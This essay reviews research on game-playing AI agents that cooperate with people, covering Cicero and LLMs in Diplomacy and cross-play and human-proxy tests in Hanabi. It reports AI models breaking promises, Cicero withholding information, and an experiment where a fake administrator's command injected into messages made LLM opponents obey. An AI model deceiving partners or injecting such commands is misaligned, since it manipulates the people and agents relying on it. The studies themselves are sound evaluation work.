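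To train the language model, Bakhtin and colleagues needed to know which orders each human message was about. The orders that players eventually gave were an unreliable guide, because players lie and change their minds. The researchers therefore trained a network on conversations that appeared honest and had it predict what the players would do if the conversation stopped at each message. In a small test, the predicted orders matched the message 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

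The intents made the messages more consistent with Cicero's plans. In 126 positions, experts judged 93% of unfiltered messages consistent with the plan, compared with 83% for a model given the board but not the intents. The filters were less reliable. The contradiction filter caught 65% of the messages it should have stopped and removed 24% of all messages.

### What the 40 league games prove

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022. Its average score was 25.8%, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. It also won an eight-game, 21-participant tournament within the league.

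"More than double the average human score" slightly overstates Cicero's lead, because every point Cicero won lowered the other players' average. Cicero scored 1.8 times an equal share of 14.3%, which is still a strong result in games with people who could refuse to cooperate.

The format may have helped Cicero. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, and Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that this time pressure made Cicero's mistakes less suspicious. Players also did not know that they were playing with an AI agent, though the website had told users that it took part in AI research. One player suspected a Cicero account of being a bot, but the suspicion did not spread. Cicero models how a message will affect the current turn, but not how it will affect a relationship over the rest of the game. This weakness might matter more in slower games, where people usually negotiate in more detail.

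The league games show that the complete system plays well among people, but not how much each part contributed, because Cicero did not compete against versions of itself that lacked the anchor, the messages or the human data.

### Strategy and persuasion

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested how much Cicero's success depends on communication. They ran 180 games in which Cicero controlled all seven powers, but only three of the seven copies could send messages. Depending on the game, those three sent normal messages, only messages about game actions, or random messages from old games.

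Playing France instead of Russia, the median power, added 2.8 supply centres. The best form of communication, messages only about game actions, added 0.2, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero wins mainly through strategy.

This result is convincing for games among copies of Cicero, but people may react differently to a silent player. The copies share the same model of how people play, so they can often predict each other without a message. A person may need a message to know that Cicero is seeking an alliance, and may distrust a player who never replies. The silent copies also kept their human anchor, so the experiment does not show that strategy could replace human data.

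Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 24 games with people. Cicero won 20 of them, but its copies filled 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally strong. In each game, two to four people faced three to five agents with the same habits, much as a newcomer would among copies of DORA, so the 40 league games are a better test of whether Cicero can fit in with people.

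Players knew that these games included bots, and they became fairly good at spotting them. Their *F*-score, which accounts for both missed bots and false accusations and has a maximum of 1, rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end.

Cicero was also less persuasive than people. Wongkamjan and colleagues asked players to enter their planned orders before negotiations began, then counted an attempt at persuasion as successful if the recipient switched to an order the sender had suggested. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts with other people, and Cicero in 10.9%. Since players could often tell which powers were bots, some of this gap may come from distrust of machines rather than from poor arguments.

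### Whether Cicero is honest

Bakhtin and colleagues say they made Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partner". The *Washington Post* described it as adept at "negotiation and trickery". Wongkamjan and colleagues ran games that provide evidence for both descriptions.

People thought that 14.4% of Cicero's messages to them were lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. But an automatic comparison of promises with orders suggested that Cicero broke a commitment in only 0.76% of its messages to people, while people did so in 1.2% of their messages to Cicero and 1.5% of their messages to each other. Players are evidently poor at detecting lies, since they recognised only five of the 45 messages that other people admitted were lies.

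The automatic count is not very accurate either. About half of the broken commitments it reported were false alarms, and it missed 29% of the real ones. It covered only promises about particular moves, so it could not detect a player who agreed to an alliance and then betrayed it. The figures suggest that Cicero broke its word less often than people did, but they don't measure deception as a whole.

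Cicero can break a promise without having planned to when it made it, because each message is meant to match its current plan, and that plan may change after the next message. Only the anchor then discourages Cicero from breaking the promise, provided people usually keep such promises. The penalty for breaking it can be as small as 1.2 points of expected score, as the example with $\lambda = 0.003$ shows. Cicero also withholds information, because its filter blocks messages that would lower Cicero's own prospects, such as a warning to the victim of a planned attack.

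Cicero also shows that a strong player does not have to copy people in every respect. Bakhtin and colleagues note that lying is common in Diplomacy, but Cicero mostly avoided it and still scored far above average.

### Language models in Diplomacy

General language models have learned from large amounts of human text, which may include discussions of Diplomacy, but most have no special training for the game. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, had more than a dozen such models play full-press games, giving them a written description of the board and a list of legal moves. Each tested model played 20 games as France, with six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small, playing the other powers.

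Larger models generally did better, and OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot's Kimi-K2 scored highest. But the game engine rejected 6 to 14% of the models' orders as invalid. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may make fewer such errors.

When Duffy and colleagues rewrote the prompt to encourage attacks, Mistral-Small, another small model, ordered its units to hold their positions 24.1% of the time, down from 58.9%. Similar changes raised Devstral-Small's wins as France from three games in ten to nine in ten. A few lines of advice from people who know the game can thus replace some of what an agent might otherwise learn from thousands of human games, at least against weak opponents.

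The models often broke promises. A study of four of them used a language model to judge whether promises were kept. By its count, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2%. Three of the four models broke promises to support another unit more often than any other kind, about two-thirds to three-quarters of the time. These rates are not comparable with Cicero's 0.76%, which is a share of all messages. They also don't show that the models meant to deceive, since a failure to act counted as a broken promise.

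Success among language models can be a misleading guide to success among people. In one experiment by Duffy and colleagues, Turkey had to win over six hostile powers, all played by Mistral-Small. One of the most effective methods was inserting a fake administrator's command that told the recipient to obey. This made other powers less hostile in 31% of cases, but it would hardly work on people. The experiment included no human players, so its results don't show whether the models would do well among them.

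Other tests have the same limitation or change the game itself. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) divides the seven powers among two to five agents, so one model commands several powers, which don't have to negotiate with each other. With only two agents, the need to fit in with strangers largely disappears.

Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025, *DipLLM*) trained a language model specifically for no-press Diplomacy. The model selects an order for one unit at a time, taking its earlier choices into account, so that it doesn't have to choose among all combinations of orders at once. Xu and colleagues report that it outperformed Cicero with only 1.5% as much training data, a figure they estimated from the computing power each project used.

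DipLLM still relied on human games indirectly, through DipNet, an existing model that imitates human players. Its training positions came from games played by DipNet, and piKL-Hedge chose the target moves with DipNet as the anchor. DipLLM needed fewer simulated games, but its human habits came from DipNet.

### What the human data is needed for

The clearest evidence on how human data helps comes from the varied pool of programs in which Diplodocus outscored BRBot and DORA. Bakhtin and colleagues also tested other agents in that pool, which had the same network design but used human games differently. Each score has a standard error of about one point.

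| Agent | Use of human games | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | None | 13 |
| HedgeBot | Networks for search, with no self-play | 14 |
| DNVI | Starting point for self-play | 15 |
| BRBot | Clone as the training partner | 18 |
| DNVI-NPU | Starting point, and source of moves during self-play | 20 |
| Diplodocus | Anchor throughout self-play | 28–29 |

Starting self-play from a human clone added only about two points to DORA's score, and searching with human-trained networks but no self-play did no better. The large gain came from keeping self-play anchored to the human clone throughout training. The pool may exaggerate this gain, because five of its eight standard members also used DiL-piKL and so played somewhat like Diplodocus. But DORA's weak result in the human tournament also suggests that the anchor helps.

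This evidence doesn't prove that a strong no-press player needs human data, because DORA is only one self-play method and its training had not reached a natural limit. When Bakhtin and colleagues briefly trained an earlier from-scratch agent with DORA's method of finding new moves, its score among six SearchBots rose from 3.5% to 8.0%. Better exploration might raise it further. More self-play alone seems less promising, because the agents that started from human data did worse with human-like partners the longer they trained.

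Other methods without human data might do better, but each is hard to apply to Diplomacy. Other-Play needs interchangeable parts, such as Hanabi's colours, while Diplomacy's seven powers start in different positions on an irregular map. Off-belief learning reinterprets earlier moves, but Diplomacy players move at the same time. Fictitious Co-Play could in principle train an agent with many separately trained partners, but the main DORA run alone used 192 graphics processors. In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues noted that no such method had been shown to compete with people in a large cooperative setting.

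Full-press Diplomacy requires some human data, because agents that invent their own language by self-play will almost certainly not invent English, and their human allies would not understand them. But the data need not be records of Diplomacy games. General language models can write fluent English and discuss alliances without them. These studies do not test whether such models also know enough about how people keep and break agreements to play well with them.

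## Whether agents that cooperate with each other also cooperate with people

Hu and colleagues describe cross-play as a "cheap proxy" for testing with people. Even if agents need a high cross-play score to play well with people, agents with equally high scores could still differ widely in how well they play with human partners. Only a few trials have paired people with agents whose cross-play scores are known.

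### The Other-Play trial

Hu and colleagues recruited 20 members of a board-game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with an Other-Play agent, which had also learned to predict its own cards, and one with a self-play agent that Hu and Foerster had released. Hu and colleagues picked both agents for their strong cross-play and told participants nothing about how either played. Some decks are much harder than others, so they used each deck twice, once with each agent, and with a different person each time.

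People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, with standard errors of about 1.2 points. They lost all their lives in 45% of games with Other-Play and 85% with self-play. Other-Play won on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and lost on three. If the agents were equally good, the probability of Other-Play winning at least 15 of the 18 untied comparisons would be 0.004.

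The 6.6-point difference is almost four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be luck, even in such a small trial. But the trial tested only one agent of each kind, and the two came from separate projects whose training differed in other ways, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from relabelling, or how much agents trained by the same method vary when they play with people. A score of 15.75 also isn't especially high, since Hu and colleagues mention an earlier hand-written agent, designed for human partners, that averaged about 15.

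The self-play agent lost 17 of its 20 games with people despite scoring 20.99 in cross-play, so a good cross-play score doesn't guarantee good play with people. Agents trained with the same software can evidently share habits that people don't have.

### Similar scores, different opinions

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) compared the Other-Play agent with SmartBot, the hand-written program that had failed with learned partners in Bard and colleagues' matches. They expected people to score higher with Other-Play and to prefer it, because its designers had trained it to play with unfamiliar partners. After a practice game, 29 people played three games with each agent without knowing which was which.

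The scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.71), but people favoured SmartBot on seven of eight direct comparisons, including trust, reliability and how well each side understood the other. The exception was mental workload, partly because some people found Other-Play undemanding once they had given up cooperating with it. After several unsuccessful hints, one participant complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

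The 19 people who rated their experience above 5 on a seven-point scale judged Other-Play much more harshly than the other ten did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about equally. One experienced player earned 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot, but expressed the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which is difficult with an unpredictable partner. They also note that people often agree on conventions before a game and discuss the game afterwards, whereas Other-Play prepares agents for strangers trained in the same way.

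A non-significant difference doesn't prove that the agents were equally good. Each person played only three games with each agent, and scores rose during the session as people learned. Siu and colleagues also chose not to match the decks, arguing that the Other-Play trial used only two decks and so covered too little of the game. But Hu and colleagues describe 20 comparisons, each on its own deck, so this criticism appears mistaken. Matching decks would have made the scores easier to compare.

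### Eight agents and 241 people

Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, directly tested whether agents' results with each other predict their results with people. They had agents from a large pool play 125 games in each pairing, and distinguished cross-play between separate runs of one method from cross-play between different methods. They then selected eight agents and recruited 241 people, each of whom played four games with one agent and four with another. The first game with each agent did not count.

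| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play, same method | Cross-play, other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 21.27 | 21.17 | 12.54 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.43 | 23.30 | 14.82 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.17 | 23.93 | 13.54 |
| Other-Play with card prediction | 23.90 | 23.00 | 16.40 |
| Any-Play with card prediction | 23.13 | 22.00 | 16.13 |
| SmartBot | 23.29 | – | 10.39 |
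| HolmesBot (hand-written) | 20.68 | – | 6.20 |
| RandomBot | 1.18 | – | 1.64 |

Other-Play and Any-Play cooperated best with agents trained by other methods, but people scored lower with them than with the off-belief agents and gave them low ratings for teamwork. Cross-play scores within a method also didn't reliably predict scores with people. Level 4 of off-belief learning ranked first on both, but level 1 ranked below Other-Play and Any-Play in cross-play even though people scored higher with it.

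The pool may have favoured Other-Play because it contained several variants of SAD, the method to which Hu and colleagues had added Other-Play. Some of Other-Play's unfamiliar partners were therefore closely related to it. Siu and colleagues acknowledge that a different pool could make this kind of cross-play seem a better or worse predictor. A cross-play score between methods always depends on which methods the researcher includes, and nobody has a principled way to choose a pool that represents people.

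Siu and colleagues also correlated each machine measure with how people rated the agent as a teammate. Without RandomBot, which is an extreme case, the correlation was only 0.05 for cross-play between methods and 0.23 for cross-play within a method. The score people achieved with the agent correlated at 0.20 with their ratings. The strongest correlation, 0.33, was for a measure of how closely each move depends on the partner's previous move. People preferred a moderate level of dependence.

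Obvious mistakes seem to matter more than such small correlations suggest. Participants could press a button whenever they found their partner's last move questionable. In 43% of the cases where they pressed it after the agent played a card, the agent already had enough information to know the card was unplayable. An agent could lose its partner's trust even if it made very few of these moves.

The low correlations are weaker evidence against cross-play than they seem. Each agent has only one cross-play score, but people rate the same agent differently, so even a measure that ranked the agents perfectly could correlate weakly with individual ratings. The comparison also included only seven agents besides RandomBot, three of which were levels of the same method. Recruiting more people makes each agent's average more precise but doesn't add agents to the comparison.

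Including RandomBot also affects one of the paper's more surprising claims, that agents' scores with each other predict people's ratings better than people's own scores with the agents do. With RandomBot included, the ratings had a correlation of 0.45 with self-play scores and 0.35 with human-AI scores. Without it, the correlation for self-play fell to 0.17, below the 0.20 for human-AI scores. The correlation for cross-play within a method remained slightly higher than that for human-AI scores, but it covers only the five learned agents.

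The larger trial did not clearly repeat the earlier preference for SmartBot, since participants gave SmartBot and Other-Play similar teamwork ratings. One likely reason is that fewer of them were experienced players, the group that had disliked Other-Play most. The good ratings for off-belief learning show that people don't simply prefer hand-written programs to learned ones.

Siu and colleagues could not include agents trained on human games because the developers had not released those agents. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) reports another Hanabi trial, in which 94 people played two games each with a person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent. The researchers used the trial to develop questionnaires about cooperation, and the learned agent had trained with the rule-based one, so the trial offers little evidence on whether cross-play predicts play with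 people.

### Testing with human proxies

Human proxies offer a compromise between cross-play and trials with volunteers. For their Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge, Dizdarević and colleagues trained two proxies for two-player Hanabi using 101,096 games from the website hanab.live. They first trained clones to imitate the human players, then strengthened them through self-play, with a penalty for departing from the original clones. Dizdarević and colleagues keep the proxies private. Entrants must register their experiment in advance, and their agent then plays 1,000 games with the proxies over the internet. These rules prevent entrants from repeatedly adjusting an agent to the test.

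The extra training mainly made the proxies more reliable. The original clones lost all their lives in 11% and 18% of games with copies of themselves, while the finished proxies did so in at most 0.1%. The proxies averaged 22.55 and 22.97 points, three to four more than the clones.

Dizdarević and colleagues checked in several ways whether the proxies still played like people:

- In games kept out of training, the proxies' preferred move matched the person's 63% of the time, a few percentage points less often than the clones' did. The person's move was among the proxies' top four choices 95% of the time.
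- The proxies gave hints about as often as people did, and knew about as much about the cards they played.
- The proxies cooperated well with the original clones.
- In one game that the researchers analysed move by move, the proxies followed the site's conventions in 88% of their moves.

A separate experiment showed that the penalty was needed. Without it, further training reduced a clone's agreement with human moves from 67% to 33%. The resulting agent played well with itself but badly with the clone it had started from. With a moderate penalty, another agent averaged 23.42 points with itself and still matched 60% of human moves.

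These checks show that the proxies reproduce much of the recorded play. But the people in those records played with other people who used similar conventions, so the checks don't show how a person would respond to an agent with unfamiliar conventions, which is what the challenge is meant to measure.

### What the leaderboard shows

The initial leaderboard gives these results for two-player games with the proxies. A team that loses all its lives scores zero.

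| Agent | Human games used in training | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 | 22 |
| Best response to a clone | 1,000 | 19.41 | 20 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-Play | None | 13.91 | 19 |
| Clone with further, regularised training | 1,000 | 12.76 | 15 |
| Self-play (IPPO) | None | 10.16 | 14 |
| Clone | 1,000 | 2.12 | 0 |
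| *For comparison: best response to a clone* | About 100,000 | 22.59 | 23 |
| *For comparison: proxies with their own copies* | About 100,000 | 22.76 | 23 |

Off-belief learning ranked first without using any human data. Off-belief agents also did better than Other-Play agents in the trial of 241 people and when paired with Clone Bot, which had learned from players on a different website. For this comparison, results with imitations of people matched the result with real people, while cross-play between different methods gave the opposite order.

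The best response to a clone improved from 19.41 to 22.59 when the clone learned from the full set of games instead of 1,000. The method was the same, so most of the shortfall with 1,000 games came from a lack of data. The gain was larger in three-player games, from 11.89 to 18.80. Off-belief learning scores 1.6 points higher than the best response when the clone learns from 1,000 human games and lower by about the same amount when it learns from about 100,000, so the two methods would score equally somewhere between those dataset sizes.

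The score of 22.59 probably overestimates how well the best response would do with people. Its training partner and the test proxies were cloned from the same collection of games, so the best response could have adapted to any quirks they shared. Its advantage over off-belief learning might shrink or disappear with people from outside that collection.

The leaderboard also shows that predicting people's moves and cooperating with them are different skills. The clone trained on 1,000 games matched about 46% of human moves but scored only 2.12, while the best response to such a clone matched about 25% and scored 19.41. The best response had learned moves that worked well with a human-like partner, even when a person would have chosen differently. Cross-play may be a poor test of this method because training rewards cooperation with a clone, so two best responses from separate runs could both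 play well with people but badly with each other.

The scores rank these particular agents more precisely than they rank the methods used to train them. Dizdarević and colleagues used an off-belief agent that its developers had already trained and released, but trained the other agents themselves, including only one self-play agent and one Fictitious Co-Play agent. The Fictitious Co-Play agent trained with 144 partners drawn from 36 runs, so the result is evidence against the idea that success with varied partners in Overcooked carries over easily to Hanabi, though a better-tuned version might still do well.

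### What a lost game is worth

How much the scoring rule matters depends on how often a team loses all its lives. Let $b$ be the share of games a team loses in this way, $m_s$ its average score in the games it survives, and $m_l$ the average number of cards it has placed when it loses. If the team keeps its points, its average is

$$(1-b)\,m_s + b\,m_l.$$

If a lost game scores zero, the average falls by $b\,m_l$. *The Convention Gap* calls this rule strict scoring, and the rule that lets a lost game keep its points partial scoring.

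The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking. Suppose a cautious agent always survives and scores 17, while a bolder agent loses 30% of its games after placing 15 cards on average and scores 23 in the others. The bolder agent averages 20.6 under partial scoring, which beats the cautious agent, but only 16.1 under strict scoring, which does not. An agent trained under partial scoring may also take risks that would lower its average under strict scoring.

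Other-Play and Fictitious Co-Play show a similar pattern on the leaderboard. Fictitious Co-Play has a slightly higher mean, but Other-Play's median is three points higher. Other-Play seems to do well in most games and score zero in many others. If its successful games averaged about 20 points, its mean of 13.91 would imply that it lost about 30% of its games. Other-Play could well rank ahead if teams kept their points when they lost.

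The Other-Play trial used partial scoring, which counts points from lost games. The Other-Play agent would still have beaten the self-play agent under strict scoring, which gives lost games zero. The self-play agent survived only three of its 20 games, and a game is worth at most 25 points, so its average could have been at most 3.75. The Other-Play agent survived 11 games, so its average would have been between 4.95 and 13.75. The lower bound comes from its total of 315 points under partial scoring. Its nine lost games can have contributed at most 24 points each, which leaves at least 99 from the games it survived. However, the comparison by deck would have been less informative, because people lost with both agents on at least six decks, and those would have been tied at zero.

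The 15.75 from this trial therefore can't be compared with Other-Play's 13.91 on the leaderboard, or with the 17.18 that piKL3, the human-regularised agent, averaged with volunteers under strict scoring. The participants also differed. Reporting both averages and the share of games lost would avoid much of this confusion.

### How well the proxies represent people

All the games used to build the proxies follow the H-Group conventions, which the hanab.live community has written down. Dizdarević and colleagues argue that this is less restrictive than it sounds, because players learn different parts of the system and combine them in different ways. But the games still come only from people who have studied a shared system. An agent could play well with these people but poorly with a family that has never learned the conventions, or the reverse.

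The records may also leave out many of the games that went wrong. Bard and colleagues noticed that online players often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach. *The Convention Gap* collected the 1,500 most recent two-player games from hanab.live and discarded 420 of them as unfinished. In the challenge's dataset, two-player games average 23.09 points and none scores zero. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) gives an average of 17 for human pairs on the same site. The two figures presumably cover different selections of games, and the higher one is a poor guide to how well ordinary players do.

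The further training could introduce another bias, because it rewarded the proxies for scoring well with their own copies. They may therefore be steadier than people and better at avoiding lost games. The training might also favour agents made the same way, although there is no sign of that on the leaderboard, where the regularised clone trained on 1,000 games scored only 12.76.

People also change during a session. In the 2021 trial, scores rose as participants got used to the task, and some stopped trying to cooperate with a partner they distrusted. Dizdarević and colleagues point out that their proxies have a memory and can react when a partner behaves unexpectedly. But the proxies learned from games between people with similar conventions and then from games with their own copies, so they had little chance to learn to deal with a very different partner. They also keep no memory from one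 game to the next.

Dizdarević and colleagues agree that final validation of the proxies requires games with people, which they left to future work. For now, a high score with the proxies is good evidence that an agent can work with H-Group conventions, but weaker evidence that it would play well with people in general.

### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive trial would need many more agents, because the question is whether a machine test ranks agents in the same order as a test with people does. With seven agents, a correlation of 0.7 between their average scores in the two tests would not be statistically significant at the 5% level. With 20 agents, a correlation of 0.45 would be. The trial should include several separate runs of each method, so that one unusual run doesn't decide the result.

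Studies with human partners should also include agents for which the machine tests disagree. First-level off-belief learning agents have modest cross-play scores but did well with people. Agents trained as best responses to clones of human players may do well with people and badly with each other. Forkel and colleagues' agents, trained with a large entropy bonus, have very high cross-play scores, but their training uses neither human data nor a rule that keeps their hints grounded. If those agents also did well with people, the case for using cross-play to predict cooperation with people would be much stronger.

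Each agent would play the same decks with both casual players and H-Group players. People would play several games with each partner, so that researchers could separate how they play at first from what they learn later. Some participants would play with both the proxies and other people, to test whether the proxies are realistic partners. Researchers would fix the analysis in advance and report scores under both rules.

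Testing 20 agents would take a manageable number of games. In the Other-Play trial, scores with the Other-Play agent had a standard deviation of about 5.5 points per game. With that much variation, detecting a two-point difference between two agents 80% of the time takes roughly 120 games per agent, or 2,400 games for 20 agents. Testing two groups of players separately would double that. The trial with 241 people produced more than 1,400 games that counted.

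The researchers could then compare each group's ranking with the rankings from cross-play within a method, cross-play between methods, and play with the proxies. If play with the proxies predicted results only for H-Group players, the remedy would be to build proxies from other communities' games. If it failed to predict results for either group, the more likely problem would be that a fixed imitation doesn't respond to an unfamiliar partner as a person does.

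## What human conventions contain that trained agents miss

Off-belief learning ranked first on the Hanabi leaderboard without using any human games, which suggests that an agent can reach many human conventions by reasoning from the rules. *An Exercise in Rational Cooperation and Communication*, an essay by a Hanabi player, similarly argues that human players' norms are focal points that arise naturally from the rules. But many online players learn their conventions from the H-Group's written system, which comes with a beginner's guide. Scores alone aren't enough to identify which conventions an agent has to learn from people, because a low score doesn't show which ones the partners failed to share.

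### The convention gap

*The Convention Gap*, by Makoto Fukushima, Hua-Dong Xiong and Ehsan Moradi Pari, looks for conventions in plays that succeed more often than they should. For each card someone plays, a program calculates the *literal failure probability*, which is the chance that the play will fail given only the grounded information from the hints and the cards in view. The *convention gap* is the average of these probabilities minus the share of plays that failed:

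$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat p_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i.$$

Here $N$ is the number of plays, $\hat p_i$ is the literal failure probability of play $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the play failed and 0 if it succeeded.

In the paper's example, hints have narrowed a card down to red or blue and to a rank from 2 to 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 would be playable. The player can see one red 2, one red 3, one red 4 and one blue 3 in the partner's hand and the discard pile, as well as the cards on the stacks. That leaves these copies unseen:

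| | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Three of the eight unseen copies are playable, so the literal failure probability is 5/8. If players succeed with such cards more than 37.5% of the time, the gap is positive. The calculation is this simple only because the player has no hints about the other cards in their hand. With such hints, the program would have to weigh every possible combination of cards in the hand.

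### What a positive gap proves

Over many games, the gap approaches zero if three conditions hold:

1. The shuffle is fair.
2. The partner's choices depend on the hidden cards only through what the rules then reveal. A partner who picks one of the player's cards at random and names its colour meets this condition. A partner who looks for playable cards to hint does not.
3. The player acts only on the record of the game, without outside help such as a chat message.

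Under these conditions, every deck that fits the record gives the partner's actions the same probability. Those probabilities cancel in Bayes' rule, so the literal prediction is correct on average. In a simulation of about two million plays that met all three conditions, the gap was −0.01 percentage points.

If the first and third conditions hold, a positive gap shows that the partner's choices revealed more than the literal content of the hints. It doesn't prove that the players shared a convention, or even that the player drew an inference. One simulated player that simply played hinted cards had a gap of +15.5 points because its partner hinted playable cards.

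The size of the gap doesn't measure skill either. A player who plays only cards certain to succeed has a gap of zero, however much the partner's hints convey. Positive and negative gaps in different situations can also cancel out.

### People and agents on one scale

*The Convention Gap* compares four sets of two-player games. The human pairs played 425 games on hanab.live. The games between people and AI partners come from a 2017 study by Eger, Martens and Alfaro Cordoba. Fukushima and his co-authors simulated the other two sets, one among seven rule-based agents and one pairing off-belief agents with copies of themselves.

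| Players | Plays | Literal failure probability (%) | Actual failures (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human pairs | 9,017 | 31.4 | 5.3 | +26.2 |
| People with AI partners | 15,472 | 39.1 | 22.7 | +16.4 |
| Rule-based agents | 62,479 | 8.0 | 8.6 | −0.6 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 22,791 | 7.8 | 6.3 | +1.6 |
| Level 2 | 24,204 | 15.4 | 3.0 | +12.4 |
| Level 3 | 24,538 | 19.1 | 2.2 | +16.9 |
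| Level 4 | 24,731 | 22.3 | 2.5 | +19.9 |
| Level 5 | 24,871 | 24.1 | 2.4 | +21.7 |

Human pairs often passed over the card that looked safest based on literal information. If they had played that card on the same turns, they would have failed 15.6% of the time, about three times as often as they did. This gap suggests, but does not prove on its own, that the players used what their partners' choices revealed.

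The rule-based agents' result is weak evidence about AI in general, because nearly 82% of their plays were certain to succeed, which keeps the gap near zero. Off-belief agents took more risks at each level, yet from level 2 on they failed less often than at level 1. By level 5 they had reached more than four-fifths of the human gap without learning from any human games.

People may also have expected conventions that their AI partners didn't follow. Whether people played with each other or with an AI, about 5% of their plays were cards that no hint had touched. In human pairs, these plays failed only 22.3% of the time, despite a literal failure probability of 68.5%. With AI partners, they failed 84.3% of the time, more than the literal probability of 72.2%. A simpler possibility is that the agents tend to hint playable cards, which would make the cards they leave unhinted less likely to be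 playable.

The gap can show where play departs from the literal prediction, but not which rule the players had in mind. *The Hidden Rules of Hanabi*, a qualitative study by Sidji, Smith and Rogerson (2023), catalogued such rules. *The Convention Gap* lists several candidate rules that overlap with that catalogue: playing the newest card, hinting only cards that the partner will eventually play, and drawing conclusions from the timing of a hint.

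### Partners that choose hints for their effect

In each game with an AI partner, the partner was one of three agents, chosen at random. *Outer* gives information that the person lacks. *Intentional* predicts how the person will respond to each hint and picks the one that best serves its plans for their cards. *Full* does the same, and also treats the hints it receives as requests to play or discard.

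People took similar literal risks with all three agents but failed less often with the two that reason about intent. They failed on 34.4% of their plays with Outer, 17.6% with Intentional and 14.4% with Full, and the gaps were +6.2, +20.2 and +24.1 points. Among participants who played at least three games with both Full and Outer, 22 had a larger gap with Full and none with Outer, with an average difference of 19.7 points. This comparison rules out stable differences between participants as an explanation, but not the effects of practice.

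Outer's hints excluded slightly more possibilities across the person's whole hand, 39% compared with about 36% for Full and Intentional. But when people played a card right after a hint, they failed 30.8% of the time with Outer and around 8% with the other two. Full and Intentional predict a person's response using rules that their programmers wrote by hand, not rules learned from human games.

People also seem to find hints more human when they imply more than they state. In a 2019 study by Liang and colleagues, 41% of participants thought a teammate that gave such hints was human, compared with 24% for an agent that chose hints for their literal information.

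Two participants made 53% of the plays used to calculate the overall figure of +16.4 for people with AI partners. Giving every participant equal weight lowers the figure only to +14.6.

### Conventions that people and agents share

In a follow-up, Fukushima and Puphal broke the gap down by situation. They sorted plays by features such as the partner's last move, the hints about the played card and its position in the hand. Twenty-one situations were common enough to compare across people and all five levels of off-belief learning.

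Level-5 agents rarely failed when they played a card immediately after a colour hint had touched it. A colour hint doesn't reveal the card's rank, so these plays had a literal failure probability of 41.1%, but only 0.8% failed. This gap of 40.3 points is almost identical to the 40.9 points for people, and these plays account for about three-quarters of level 5's total gap. The agents had evidently come to treat a colour hint as a sign that the card is playable, although they started from a policy of random moves.

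The agents don't have to act on the hint immediately. Their gaps were largest, at about 62 points, on cards whose colour they knew but which they had held back for at least one turn.

Fukushima and Puphal then measured how far each level's gaps were from the human ones. They set aside 11 situations in which the human gap exceeded every level's, and treated the rest as shared conventions. On these, the first step beyond literal play removed most of the distance, cutting the average from 15.9 points at level 1 to 4.1 at level 2. Level 5 was 2.4 points closer to people than level 2, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% interval −0.6 to 3.5).

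The method somewhat favours that conclusion. In situations where people exceed every level, they are closest to the level with the largest gap, often level 5, so excluding those situations removes much of that level's advantage. But more steps of the same reasoning don't seem to explain the human lead, because no mixture of the five levels reproduced the human pattern.

Conventions can lower scores when only one partner has them. Level-5 agents failed on 13.3% of their plays after a colour hint from a level-1 partner, which had not given the hint as a signal to play. These mixed pairs averaged 19.33 points, less than the 21.09 that a level-1 agent averaged with a copy of itself.

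### Hints that point to another card

The clearest human advantage was in what Fukushima and Puphal call *indirect reference*, where the partner gives a hint about one card and the player immediately plays a different one. H-Group players learn a family of such moves called *finesses*. Suppose, for example, that the stacks are empty and a player learns that their third card is a 2. They can't play a 2 yet, so the hint seems to waste a token. But if the pair has agreed that such a hint also means "play your newest card first", the player plays that card, trusting that it is a 1.

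Human players followed a colour hint 193 times by playing a card that no hint had ever touched. Taken literally, the hint showed only that this card was not the named colour. Based on literal information alone, the plays had a 69.6% chance of failing, but only 5.7% failed.

| Hint to a different card | Share of human plays (%) | Human gap (points) | Share of level-5 plays (%) | Level-5 gap (points) |
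|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour hint | 2.64 | +61.3 | 0.28 | +13.7 |
| Rank hint | 1.33 | +41.1 | 0.19 | +10.3 |

When the partner had just played or discarded instead of hinting, the gap on unhinted cards was +29.4 points for people and +24.0 for level 5, which was not a significant difference. The agents had apparently learned to draw conclusions when a partner gave no warning, but not when a partner hinted another card.

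Indirect reference is a small part of human play. When each gap is multiplied by how often the situation arises, indirect reference accounts for about 2.2 points of the total human gap of 26.2. Those 2.2 points are roughly half of the human lead over level 5.

Fukushima and Puphal suggest that off-belief learning may be unable to express a hint about one card that is meant to get another played. If agents at one level never give such hints, the next level has none to build on. That explains why the convention didn't appear, but results from five levels of one method don't prove that it couldn't.

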